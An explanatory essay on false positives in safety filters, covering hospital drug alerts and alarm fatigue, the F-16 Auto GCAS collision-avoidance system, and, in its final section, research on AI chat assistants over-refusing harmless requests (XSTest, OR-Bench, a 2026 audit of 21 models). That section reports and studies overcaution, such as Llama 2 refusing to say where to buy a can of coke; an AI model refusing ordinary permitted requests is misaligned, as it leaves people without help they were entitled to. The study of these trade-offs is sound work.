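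*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that clinicians became more likely to override an alert about certain painkillers each time it reappeared. Fatigue may explain this, but the alert also appeared for repeat prescriptions, and a doctor who knows that the patient has already taken the drug safely has a good reason to dismiss it. Ray and colleagues suggest looking for a sustained fall in *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, which would separate the two explanations better than counting overrides.

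### The 39-fold overdose

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease entered UCSF's children's hospital for a colonoscopy. He took one pill of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. That evening, the hospital gave him 38½ pills at once.

The error came from the unit of measurement. Salber explains in *Wachter’s Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that a pharmacist had asked the doctor to change her original order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams. The software kept the original order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so when she typed 160, it multiplied the dose by the boy's weight, which the figures imply was about 38.5 kilograms.

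Software at UCSF detected an overdose and alerted the doctor, who clicked past the warning. It then alerted the pharmacist, who did the same. In *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*, Wachter attributes this to the number of alerts they faced. UCSF's doctors received 30,000 a month and its pharmacists 160,000. Wachter was a senior physician at UCSF and interviewed the staff involved for a book about computers in medicine.

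None of the later steps stopped the order. In an interview for Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter says that a technician filling it by hand would probably have stopped to ask about so many pills, but a robot now did this job. The nurse, who was working on an unfamiliar ward, thought the dose was strange. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she relied on the barcode scanner, which confirmed that 39 pills matched the order but did not check whether the order was safe.

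Hours later the boy had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived, after about an extra week in intensive care.

Wachter's account is good evidence that alert fatigue contributed, because he spoke to the people who dismissed the warnings. It probably wasn't the only cause. Mark Graban, who had read the book and interviewed Wachter, recalled that the pharmacist trusted the doctor and assumed the dose was part of a new research protocol. If so, the pharmacist had thought about the dose and reached the wrong conclusion. The nurse's mistake was closer to the opposite of alert fatigue, since she trusted a safety check too much. She also assumed the order was right because a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved it.

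### A trial of an alert that was hard to dismiss

A hospital could try to prevent such errors by making alerts harder to click past. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania had already tested this idea in a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007. They published the results in 2010.

The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole (Septra). Taking both greatly increases the risk of bleeding. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called this one of very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so blocking ought to work here if it works for any interaction.

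An ordinary alert, or soft stop, warns the clinician but lets the order through, whereas a hard stop blocks it. Strom and colleagues tested a "nearly hard stop", which blocked orders for a particular drug combination unless the clinician certified, through a deliberately inconvenient procedure, that the patient needed both drugs. They randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners to this system or to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination. The university's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from anyone would be unfair.

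The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for the two drugs, and 342 of these triggered an alert. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. By this measure, the nearly hard stop succeeded in 111 of 194 cases (57.2%) and the existing practice in 20 of 148 (13.5%).

The system also delayed treatment for four patients who needed the drugs immediately. Two went without the antibiotic and two without warfarin for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The trial ended after about six months, and its registry entry gives the reason as "four adverse events encountered".

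Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying the system "actually hurt people". He may have meant the delays in treatment, since going without a needed anticoagulant or antibiotic is dangerous even if the patient recovers.

The trial counted an abandoned order as a success even if the patient needed the drug, so false positives could make the alert look more effective. This weakness matters for any blocking filter. The trial also measured what clinicians ordered rather than how many patients bled.

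At the control group's rate, clinicians would have abandoned about 26 of the 194 orders anyway, so the nearly hard stop prevented about 85 that would otherwise have gone ahead. With four harmful delays, that is one delay for every 21 extra orders stopped. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the system was worth having only if at least one in 21 of those orders would have caused a serious bleed. If a delay is a tenth as bad, the threshold falls to about one in 210. Because there were only four delays, the true ratio could easily be several times higher or lower.

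Penn went back to having a pharmacist call the prescriber. About 300 of its patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. Unlike the software, a pharmacist can ask about the patient before anyone cancels the order.

This is unusually direct evidence that false positives led an operator to remove a filter. Unlike a resident who disconnects a smoke alarm, the people who ended the trial were protecting patients from its errors, and removing the filter may well have been right.

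### Monitors that staff turned down or off

In April 2013 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued a national warning about medical alarms. It estimated that 85% to 99% of alarm signals need no clinical response, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Safety*. Staff may become used to the noise, turn down the volume, set alarm limits outside the safe range or switch alarms off, according to Health Data Management's *Joint Commission Issues Alert on Medical Device Alarm Fatigue*.

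Hospitals and others reported 98 alarm-related events to the Joint Commission between January 2009 and June 2012. According to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation, 80 resulted in death, 13 in permanent loss of function and five in extra care or a longer stay. A separate US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database listed 566 alarm-related deaths. Becker's dates these to the five and a half years from January 2005, but the Joint Commission's press release, *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013), gives a four-year period.

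These totals show that alarm problems can kill, but not how often false positives were the reason. "Alarm-related" deaths include those that happened after someone turned an alarm down and those in which staff didn't hear it or respond, and the published totals don't separate the two. The Joint Commission considers such events underreported, so the true number is probably higher.

Drew and colleagues note that the FDA and a medical-device association have warned of patients dying after staff silenced monitors. They describe a patient who died at a prestigious medical centre in 2010. The monitor gave several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. This case is stronger evidence about alarm fatigue than the national totals, because the alarms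 had sounded and investigators examined the death itself.

Data on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, offer some evidence that staff avoid a safety feature that often interrupts them. Many pumps have a library of dose limits that nurses can bypass. *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* found that hospitals with more alerts used the library less. The correlation was weak (−0.242) and could reflect other differences between hospitals, but it is consistent with frequent alerts driving nurses to bypass the library.

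### Fewer alerts, longer delays and wider limits

Hospitals can rank alerts by severity, so that only the most serious ones block an order. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how this worked at one specialist hospital:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
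| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 0.99% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but little more than 1% of the interceptions. Removing them would have spared clinicians over 52,000 messages and let through 517 prescriptions that the system had stopped. Whether that would be worthwhile depends on how dangerous those prescriptions were, which the counts don't measure. The high rate for mandatory alerts is also hard to interpret, because the Philadelphia trial shows that a stopped order may be one the patient needed.

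A hard stop may be better suited to severe dose errors than to drug interactions. Some patients need warfarin and the antibiotic together, but it's hard to imagine one who needs 39 times the usual dose of Septra. A block that applied only to such extreme doses should produce few false positives and would have stopped the UCSF order.

Wachter proposes reviewing every alert and removing those that clinicians always dismiss. This would remove a lot of clutter, but a hospital that looked only at override rates could also remove alerts that clinicians were wrong to ignore. Checking a sample of overrides against patients' records first would reduce that risk. Software could also suppress an alert for a particular patient. The study of painkiller alerts suggests a "snooze" of about a year once a clinician has decided to continue with a drug.

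Hospitals can silence some low-value monitor alarms more confidently. Guidelines recommend no treatment for accelerated ventricular rhythm, and none of its 4,361 alarms at UCSF accompanied a cardiac or respiratory arrest. The manufacturer's default was a silent message, but UCSF had made the alarm audible. Restoring the default would have silenced a third of the alarms the researchers judged, but only about 1% of all audible alarms in the units.

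A delay would have helped more with another type of alarm. In the cardiac unit, monitors gave 6,196 alarms for changes in a part of the heart signal that can indicate poor blood supply. The usual definition requires the change to last at least a minute, and 91% of these alarms were shorter, so waiting a minute would have removed them while keeping those that met the definition for duration. The diagnosis already includes that minute, whereas Uber's one-second delay used up most of the time its car had left to stop.

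Wider limits can help when a patient's usual reading is close to the threshold. One UCSF patient had a persistent irregular rhythm and an average heart rate of 130 to 135 beats a minute. The hospital's upper limit was 130, so the monitor gave 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms and another 15,296 for the rhythm, which staff already knew about. Together they averaged 211 an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues say the nurse could have raised the limit to 150, the manufacturer's default, and silenced the rhythm alarm.

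Wider alarm limits would have stopped most of the noise, but staff would have been warned later if the patient's heart rate rose to 145. The Joint Commission lists badly chosen limits among the dangers of alarm fatigue, so adjusting them can help or harm, depending on whether the new limits suit the patient. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors prompt staff to tailor the settings, but their study did not test whether wider limits were safe.

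### Whether patients were better off

Most studies of prescribing alerts count alerts or orders rather than patient outcomes. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that alerts improved prescribing in 58 of 69 studies. Eleven reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. Most of the 69 studies did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

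*Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found moderately strong evidence that improved or targeted medication alert systems reduced both medication errors and harm from drugs. It found only weak evidence that medication alerts in general reduced harm.

In one randomised trial from Bell and colleagues' review, Bakker and colleagues in the Netherlands found that drug-interaction alerts reduced the prescribing of high-risk combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. Clinicians override most interaction alerts, but the ones they accept can still help patients.

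## A fighter jet system designed around nuisance

Hospitals often discover that an alert is a nuisance only after clinicians have begun to ignore it. The engineers behind the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force uses on F-16 fighters, tried to solve that problem before pilots flew with the system. When a crash into the ground is imminent, Auto GCAS takes control, pulls the aircraft up and then hands control back. Its designers gave staying out of the pilot's way a higher priority than preventing collisions.

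Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory, credits it with saving 13 pilots. The evidence that pilots accept the system because it rarely interferes is weaker and comes mainly from interviews with test pilots.

### Why the system takes control

Flying a working aircraft into the ground was the leading cause of death in US Air Force fighters, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012). The Air Force had already added several visual and spoken warnings to the F-16. A warning must come early enough for the pilot to react, so the warnings often came when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore them. They also didn't help pilots who were disoriented or had passed out because a hard turn drained blood from the brain. Burns, of the Air Force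 Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed despite the warnings. Her team concluded that a successful system would have to be "nuisance free" and able to recover the aircraft without the pilot.

A system that takes control can wait longer than one that only warns the pilot, because it doesn't need to leave time for a person to react. Waiting also makes it easier to tell a real emergency from deliberate flying. An alert pilot diving towards a hillside will normally pull up with a little time to spare. If the aircraft is still diving after that point, the pilot is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. The terrain warnings that pilots silenced in Alaska came much earlier, when a pilot flying low on purpose and one about to crash could be on the same path.

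### From terrain map to pull-up

The first version, in the mid-1980s, used a radar altimeter, which measured only the distance to the ground directly below, so it couldn't detect a mountain ahead. In 1992 the developers replaced the altimeter with a stored digital map of terrain heights. Griffin and colleagues describe how the later system works.

The system first uses satellite navigation to place the aircraft on the map, then scans the terrain the aircraft could reach. The scanned area is usually a fan spreading out from the nose. When the aircraft turns, the fan bends in the same direction. In a steep dive, it becomes an octagon, because the aircraft could pull out in any direction. The software divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps only the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the ground ahead.

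The software also repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an automatic recovery at that moment. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. The prediction allows for a short delay before the manoeuvre and for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust, according to *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of flight-test slides by NASA's project manager, Skoog.

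Finally, the software lays the predicted recovery path over the side view of the ground. As long as the path clears the terrain, the software can wait, however steeply the aircraft is diving. When the path touches the terrain, the flight controls carry out the recovery. Uber's software, by contrast, began its one-second wait only when its permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision.

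Pilots get some warning before a takeover. Two arrows on their display move toward each other as the takeover approaches, and meet when the system is about to act.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not stop pilots from carrying out their mission.
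3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the higher one wins. If preventing a collision might damage the aircraft or obstruct the mission, the system stays inactive.

This makes sense even for a safety device, because an inactive system leaves a pilot no worse off than before its invention, whereas a false activation can create a new danger. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS introduction* points out that repeated nuisance recoveries could distract or disorient a pilot, and that operators switch off automatic systems that constantly interfere, which then provide no benefit. A version that prevented 98% of crashes and stayed on would save more pilots than a perfect version that one in 40 pilots switched off.

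The designers can't have meant the ranking quite literally, because every automatic pull-up carries some risk and a system that put avoiding harm absolutely first would never act. Skoog's version of the first rule requires "reasonable certainty" that the manoeuvre won't make things worse, which amounts to a threshold. Monitoring software helps to enforce it by checking the system's components for faults and blocking a recovery if it finds one. As a result, a pilot can lose protection because of a fault that has nothing to do with the terrain.

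### Measuring nuisance with pilots' own judgement

The predicted recovery is never exactly right. The map may show a ridge as lower than it is, the navigation system may place the aircraft too high, and the autopilot may not fly the recovery precisely. NASA's testers measured these three errors separately. To allow for them, designers can add a buffer between the predicted path and the ground. A larger buffer protects against larger errors, but it also makes the system take over earlier, so it is more likely to interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose.

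*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes test flights meant to find out how early was too early for the system to intervene. Pilots flew towards terrain under various conditions and began to recover when they reached their own limit of comfort. They then rated how anxious they had been when they began to recover, which helped to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to.

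These flights gave the designers what Lyons and colleagues call a nuisance budget, the period within which an automatic recovery has to begin. It starts when pilots would no longer regard a recovery as a nuisance and ends at the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground. The budget is measured in time, whereas earlier projects had defined nuisance by height above the ground.

Skoog's slides describe how the team approached the limit safely. The team simulated every run first. Early runs left a margin of at least four seconds in which the recovery could still have started in time. For some runs, the team cut this margin to three seconds, then two, then 1.5. They stopped sooner if the crew became uncomfortable.

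A weakness of the method is that experimental test pilots aiming at a familiar peak in daylight might be comfortable closer to the ground than ordinary squadron pilots. Using their judgement would then make the system intervene later, which reduces nuisance but leaves less room for error.

### An illustration of the buffer

These numbers are illustrative, not the F-16's real settings. An aircraft is flying at 750 feet per second (about 510 mph) with its wings level. Gravity offsets roughly 1 g of the 5 g pull, so the aircraft curves upwards at about 4 g, along a circle with a radius *r* of *v*²/(4*g*), or about 4,400 feet. Pulling out of a dive at angle *γ* loses *r*(1 − cos *γ*) of height.

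Suppose the map could be off by 30 feet, the aircraft's measured height could be off by 20 feet, and the recovery could dip 15 feet lower than predicted. A buffer that covers all three errors at their worst would be 65 feet. Suppose also that the nuisance budget is 1.5 seconds.

| | 30-degree dive | 2-degree descent |
|---|---|---|
| Height lost each second before the pull-up | 375 ft | 26 ft |
| Height lost during the pull-up | 590 ft | 3 ft |
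| Takeover height with a 65-foot buffer | 650 ft | 68 ft |
| Time between takeover and the last possible moment | 0.2 s | 2.5 s |
| Largest buffer that fits the nuisance budget | 560 ft | 39 ft |

The 65-foot buffer makes the system take control only slightly earlier in the steep dive, but in the shallow descent it makes the system take control a full second before the pilot would have pulled up. The designer could cut the buffer to 39 feet, but then the aircraft would hit the ground if all three errors were at their worst. The designer should still cut it, because not interfering ranks above preventing collisions. A better map would remove this conflict, because if the map's error fell from 30 feet to 4, a 39-foot buffer would cover all three errors at their worst.

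The illustration also shows why the recovery has to be forceful. Lyons and colleagues found that pilots wanted a recovery that was "aggressive" as well as timely, and *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes this as the consensus among researchers. At 3 g instead of 5, pulling out of the steep dive would take twice the height, so the takeover would have to come about 1.6 seconds earlier, which alone would use up the nuisance budget.

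The engineers seem to have reduced both kinds of error. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that changes since 2010 to the predictions, recoveries, buffers and cockpit interface increased protection and made nuisance less likely.

### Results in testing and service

AFRL's test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*. The testers set out to trigger recoveries, so this total is evidence that the system acts when it should, but it is little evidence of how often the system activates unnecessarily. Very low flying is a better test of that. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* quotes a participant who watched the last flight kick up dirt from the desert floor with no nuisance activations. However, this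 was a single flight, described by an admirer of the system.

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves, involving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals as a minimum on 2 December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, possibly because the undated page is older.

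In one of the saves, a student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre and could not have responded to a warning. The system rolled the aircraft level and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to help.

Other cases are harder to classify, because calling something a save means judging what would have happened otherwise. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counted three saves in F-22 fighters where Lockheed Martin counted one. In one of the disputed cases, the pilot heard an alert and recovered without an automatic pull-up. The F-22's version also differs in using a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets in advance.

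Auto GCAS made twelve F-16 saves in about 12 years, or roughly one a year. Lockheed Martin puts the equipped fleet at more than 600 aircraft, so a typical jet would need the system about once in 600 years. If each jet had one nuisance activation a year, only about one activation in 600 would be justified. Most pilots would know the system only as something that occasionally took the controls from them unnecessarily, which is a strong practical argument for prioritizing avoiding nuisance activations over preventing collisions.

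These totals don't give a success rate, because they leave out any equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this type, and Lyons and colleagues describe 98% as a design figure based on past accidents. Griffin and colleagues say flight tests showed it could prevent all the past accidents that happened with the landing gear up. That excludes accidents with the gear down, when an aircraft is usually supposed to be approaching the ground.

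### Whether pilots leave it on

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and at first many didn't want it. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) describes "fierce resistance" from the pilot community despite the lives it might save. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the system's ability to avoid false alarms did the most to win their trust. Once the pilots no longer worried about interference, they became much more accepting. They also liked that the system flew the same wings-level pull-up they had learned in training.

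The fifteen test pilots had helped to develop or test the system, so they aren't a representative sample. Lyons and colleagues also don't report how often squadron pilots switch it off, and the saves show only that it was on during those flights. Even so, armed forces keep buying it. Besides Israel's order, the US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

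Pilots could also come to trust the system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who expects to be rescued every time might fly more recklessly, and that the arrows on the display could help such a pilot judge how little margin to leave. The arrows make takeovers less surprising, but used this way they could also make them more common.

### What makes this problem easier than most

Mountains don't move, so engineers can map them in advance and measure the map's errors. But Uber's software had to recognise a moving person from a few seconds of sensor data, and a drug alert depends on details that may be missing from the patient's record. For filters like these, waiting until the last moment may not make the danger much clearer.

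Auto GCAS also has an escape that nearly always works, because there is usually open sky above a fighter. By contrast, braking hard can cause a rear-end collision, and blocking a prescription can deprive a patient of a drug they need. But a fighter in a narrow canyon may not have room to climb out straight ahead, and researchers have tried giving the system a choice of routes, as Trombetta did in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*.

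The pilot also suffers most of the harm if the system misses a danger, which is a strong reason to leave it on. That can't be the whole explanation for its acceptance, because the Alaskan pilots who silenced their terrain warnings were risking their own lives too. They heard "pull up" for much of an ordinary low flight, whereas an F-16 pilot should hardly ever feel Auto GCAS take over. The comparison is consistent with the idea that nuisance made the difference, but doesn't prove it, since military pilots also fly under different rules and have a system that can save them even when they are unconscious.

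## Over-refusal in AI chat assistants

Researchers call an AI chat assistant's refusal of a harmless request over-refusal. The assistant usually has only the words of a request to judge by, whereas Auto GCAS can check a fighter's path against a map of the ground. Developers train the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, such as how to kill a person. It may then also refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program written in Python.

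At least one developer, Meta, has loosened this kind of filter after criticism. In 2023 it dropped the cautious instructions it had supplied with its Llama 2 model. The change cut outright refusals of harmless questions by more than half and reduced protection only slightly on a simple test. Many later models also refuse less. Some distinguish harmless requests from harmful ones better, while others mainly answer more of both. These studies tested models rather than people, so they can't show how often over-refusal drives businesses or users to less restrictive models.

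### How a model learns to refuse

Before safety training, a language model will often answer a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers change this with further training. A common method is to train the model on ordinary requests with good answers, plus a smaller number of harmful requests paired with refusals. Another is to reward the model for responses that people, or a second model, rate highly. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which training on a mix with about 5% refusals was often enough to produce safe responses to about 95% of harmful requests.

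Nobody has to tell the model what makes a request harmful. Training adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that a refusal becomes more likely for each harmful example. But the same parameters also shape its response to every other request. Lu and colleagues describe this side effect with an approximation. If the model learns to refuse request *x*, then for another request *x*′,

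change in the probability of refusing *x*′ ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*),

where *K* measures how similarly the model's outputs for the two requests respond to a change in its parameters.

Researchers tracked *K* during safety training for 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless ones that looked harmful and 25 ordinary ones. *K* stayed high between the harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes, so training the model to refuse a harmful request also made it more likely to refuse a harmless one that resembled it. Training also made refusals of some ordinary requests more likely. Partway through, one small model assigned a probability of about 10% to refusing to describe how a hurricane forms.

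A single word can sometimes make a model refuse a harmless question. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on 256 harmful requests that contained words such as "kill", "steal" and "shoot". Every training response explained why the request was harmful, but only responses to requests containing one chosen word also opened with a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request". When the chosen word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% for a model trained without stock refusals. It answered about as many harmless questions about killing and stealing as that model did, but fewer about money.

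A model that understood language perfectly would not mistake a question about killing a Python process for a violent request, but it would still face requests whose danger depends on who is asking. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a shopkeeper asks about popular shoplifting methods, and a shoplifter could send exactly the same message.

A chat assistant may refuse a request because it was trained to, or a separate classifier that checks requests or answers may block it, as with the misuse classifiers around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A developer can usually adjust a classifier by changing its threshold, but to adjust a trained refusal, the developer has to retrain the model or change its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's message.

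### Llama 2, Claude 2.1 and the first test sets

After Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, anecdotes soon spread about it refusing safe requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) checked these anecdotes with 250 safe questions that use dangerous-sounding language in ten different ways, such as figures of speech ("kill time") and violence in video games. The researchers then changed as few words as possible in these questions to create 200 unsafe ones. Three of them graded the responses by hand. The table shows outright refusals but not partial ones.

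| Model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

When asked where to buy a can of coke, Llama 2 responded that it could not help anyone obtain illegal drugs. It refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context, such as how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*. Röttger and colleagues blame "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react to particular words rather than to what a sentence means. They could not check this because Meta had not published Llama 2's training data.

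Meta removed the original system prompt in response to an early version of these results and other criticism, according to Röttger and colleagues. Without it, Llama 2 still didn't fully answer any of the unsafe questions, though it partly answered five instead of one. The loss in safety was small, but the questions were single, plainly worded sentences, so the test is weak evidence of how the model responds to people who disguise what they want.

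Anthropic's Claude 2.1 drew a similar complaint in 2023, in a thread titled "Claude 2.1 Refuses to kill a Python process" on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) cite the thread in *OR-Bench* as one reason for building a much larger test. They had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five harmless ones likely to provoke a refusal. Three other models then voted on which rewrites were harmless. This produced 80,000 requests, from which they selected about 1,000 hard ones that at least three leading models had refused. They also collected 600 harmful requests for comparison.

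Claude 2.1 refused 53% of the 80,000 harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Claude 3 in 2024, it said the new models refused less, and Meta said the same of Llama 3. Cui and colleagues' figures support both claims. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the requests, and the rate fell from 14% for the largest Llama 2 model they tested to 2% for the largest Llama 3 model. But Claude 3 still refused more than most of its rivals.

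Users would see refusals much less often than these percentages suggest, because the test requests were chosen to provoke them. Cui and colleagues note that a random sample of natural requests yields very few refusals. Some of the requests they classed as harmless are also debatable, such as one asking for ways to create street art while avoiding legal consequences.

### Refusing less and distinguishing better

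A model can refuse fewer harmless requests because its developer has in effect raised its threshold for refusing, or because it is better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. Cui and colleagues' results make it possible to separate these two explanations. The table shows how often each model refused the hard harmless requests and how often it accepted the harmful ones. The last column uses these two rates to estimate how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, measured as in signal detection theory by the number of standard deviations between the bell curves for harmless and harmful requests.

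| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% | 5.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% | 37.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.7% | 3.5% | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 21.3% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% | 0.7 |
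| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% | 2.0 |

Between March 2023 and January 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo began refusing far fewer harmless requests and accepting seven times as many harmful ones, almost exactly as if OpenAI had only raised the threshold for refusing. The change from Llama 2 to Llama 3 looks much the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused half as many harmless requests as Claude 3 Opus but accepted only slightly more harmful ones. GPT-4 Turbo refused harmless requests exactly as often as the later GPT-3.5 Turbo but accepted less than a tenth as many harmful ones.

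The researchers' selection of hard requests distorts some of these comparisons. They picked requests that models such as Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 and Llama 3 had refused, which makes those models look worse than newer ones that were not used in the selection. GPT-4 Turbo probably looks better than it should because it was one of the three judges of what counted as harmless. Claude 3.5 probably did improve, since Anthropic also reported that it refused less than Claude 3, but the improvement may be smaller than it appears in the table.

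### The 2026 audit of 21 models

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) reports how 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed on four test sets, including XSTest and OR-Bench. The models produced more than 7.1 million responses. Two of the models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also classified each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

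Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench. These rates had almost no correlation (*r* = −0.032, *p* = 0.89) with harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests to which a model gave an unsafe answer. The models that over-refused more were therefore not generally safer by this measure.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
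|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen2.5-7B almost entirely avoided both refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones. Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-7B seem to sit at opposite ends of a trade-off between these two errors. The Indian model Airavata made both, refusing two in five harmless requests and giving unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. A buyer who chose a model for its high refusal rate could therefore get one that is both irritating and unsafe.

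The evidence that there is no trade-off at all across models is weaker. Leaving out Airavata, an outlier, changes the correlation to about −0.38, based on the results in the paper's appendix. Even with Airavata included, 21 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, since the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.46 to 0.41. The appendix also lists 22 models rather than 21, and gives Mistral-7B an over-refusal rate of 0.04%, below the reported minimum.

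Harmful compliance was also hard to measure. The two judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (*r* = 0.990) but poorly about harmful compliance (*r* = 0.356), often because they treated answers with disclaimers or partial help differently. In one test set of harmful requests, one judge rated 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers unsafe, and the other rated 1.12% unsafe. Such random errors push a correlation towards zero, so they could hide part of a real trade-off.

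Over-refusal affects some groups of people more than others. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a test set about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a writer who was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that its reply might seem discriminatory. Airavata had the opposite problem with prompts about people with mental disabilities. It gave unsafe answers to 9% of the harmful ones, its worst result for any group.

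### Why OR-Bench found a strong trade-off

Cui and colleagues had found an apparently opposite pattern across their 32 models, in which those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

There is good evidence that making a model refuse more unsafe requests also makes it refuse more safe ones. In XSTest, the safety system prompt made Mistral 7B refuse far more unsafe questions, but also 12 times as many safe ones. When Cui and colleagues told four models to be both helpful and safe, all four refused more of both kinds of request. Lu and colleagues saw refusals of harmful and harmless requests rise together as safety training went on.

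A trade-off within every model can still disappear when different models are compared. Suppose that a weaker model separates harmful from harmless requests by two standard deviations and a stronger one by four, and that each comes in a cautious and a permissive version:

| Invented model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, cautious | 31% | 7% |
| Weaker, permissive | 7% | 31% |
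| Stronger, cautious | 7% | 0.6% |
| Stronger, permissive | 0.6% | 7% |

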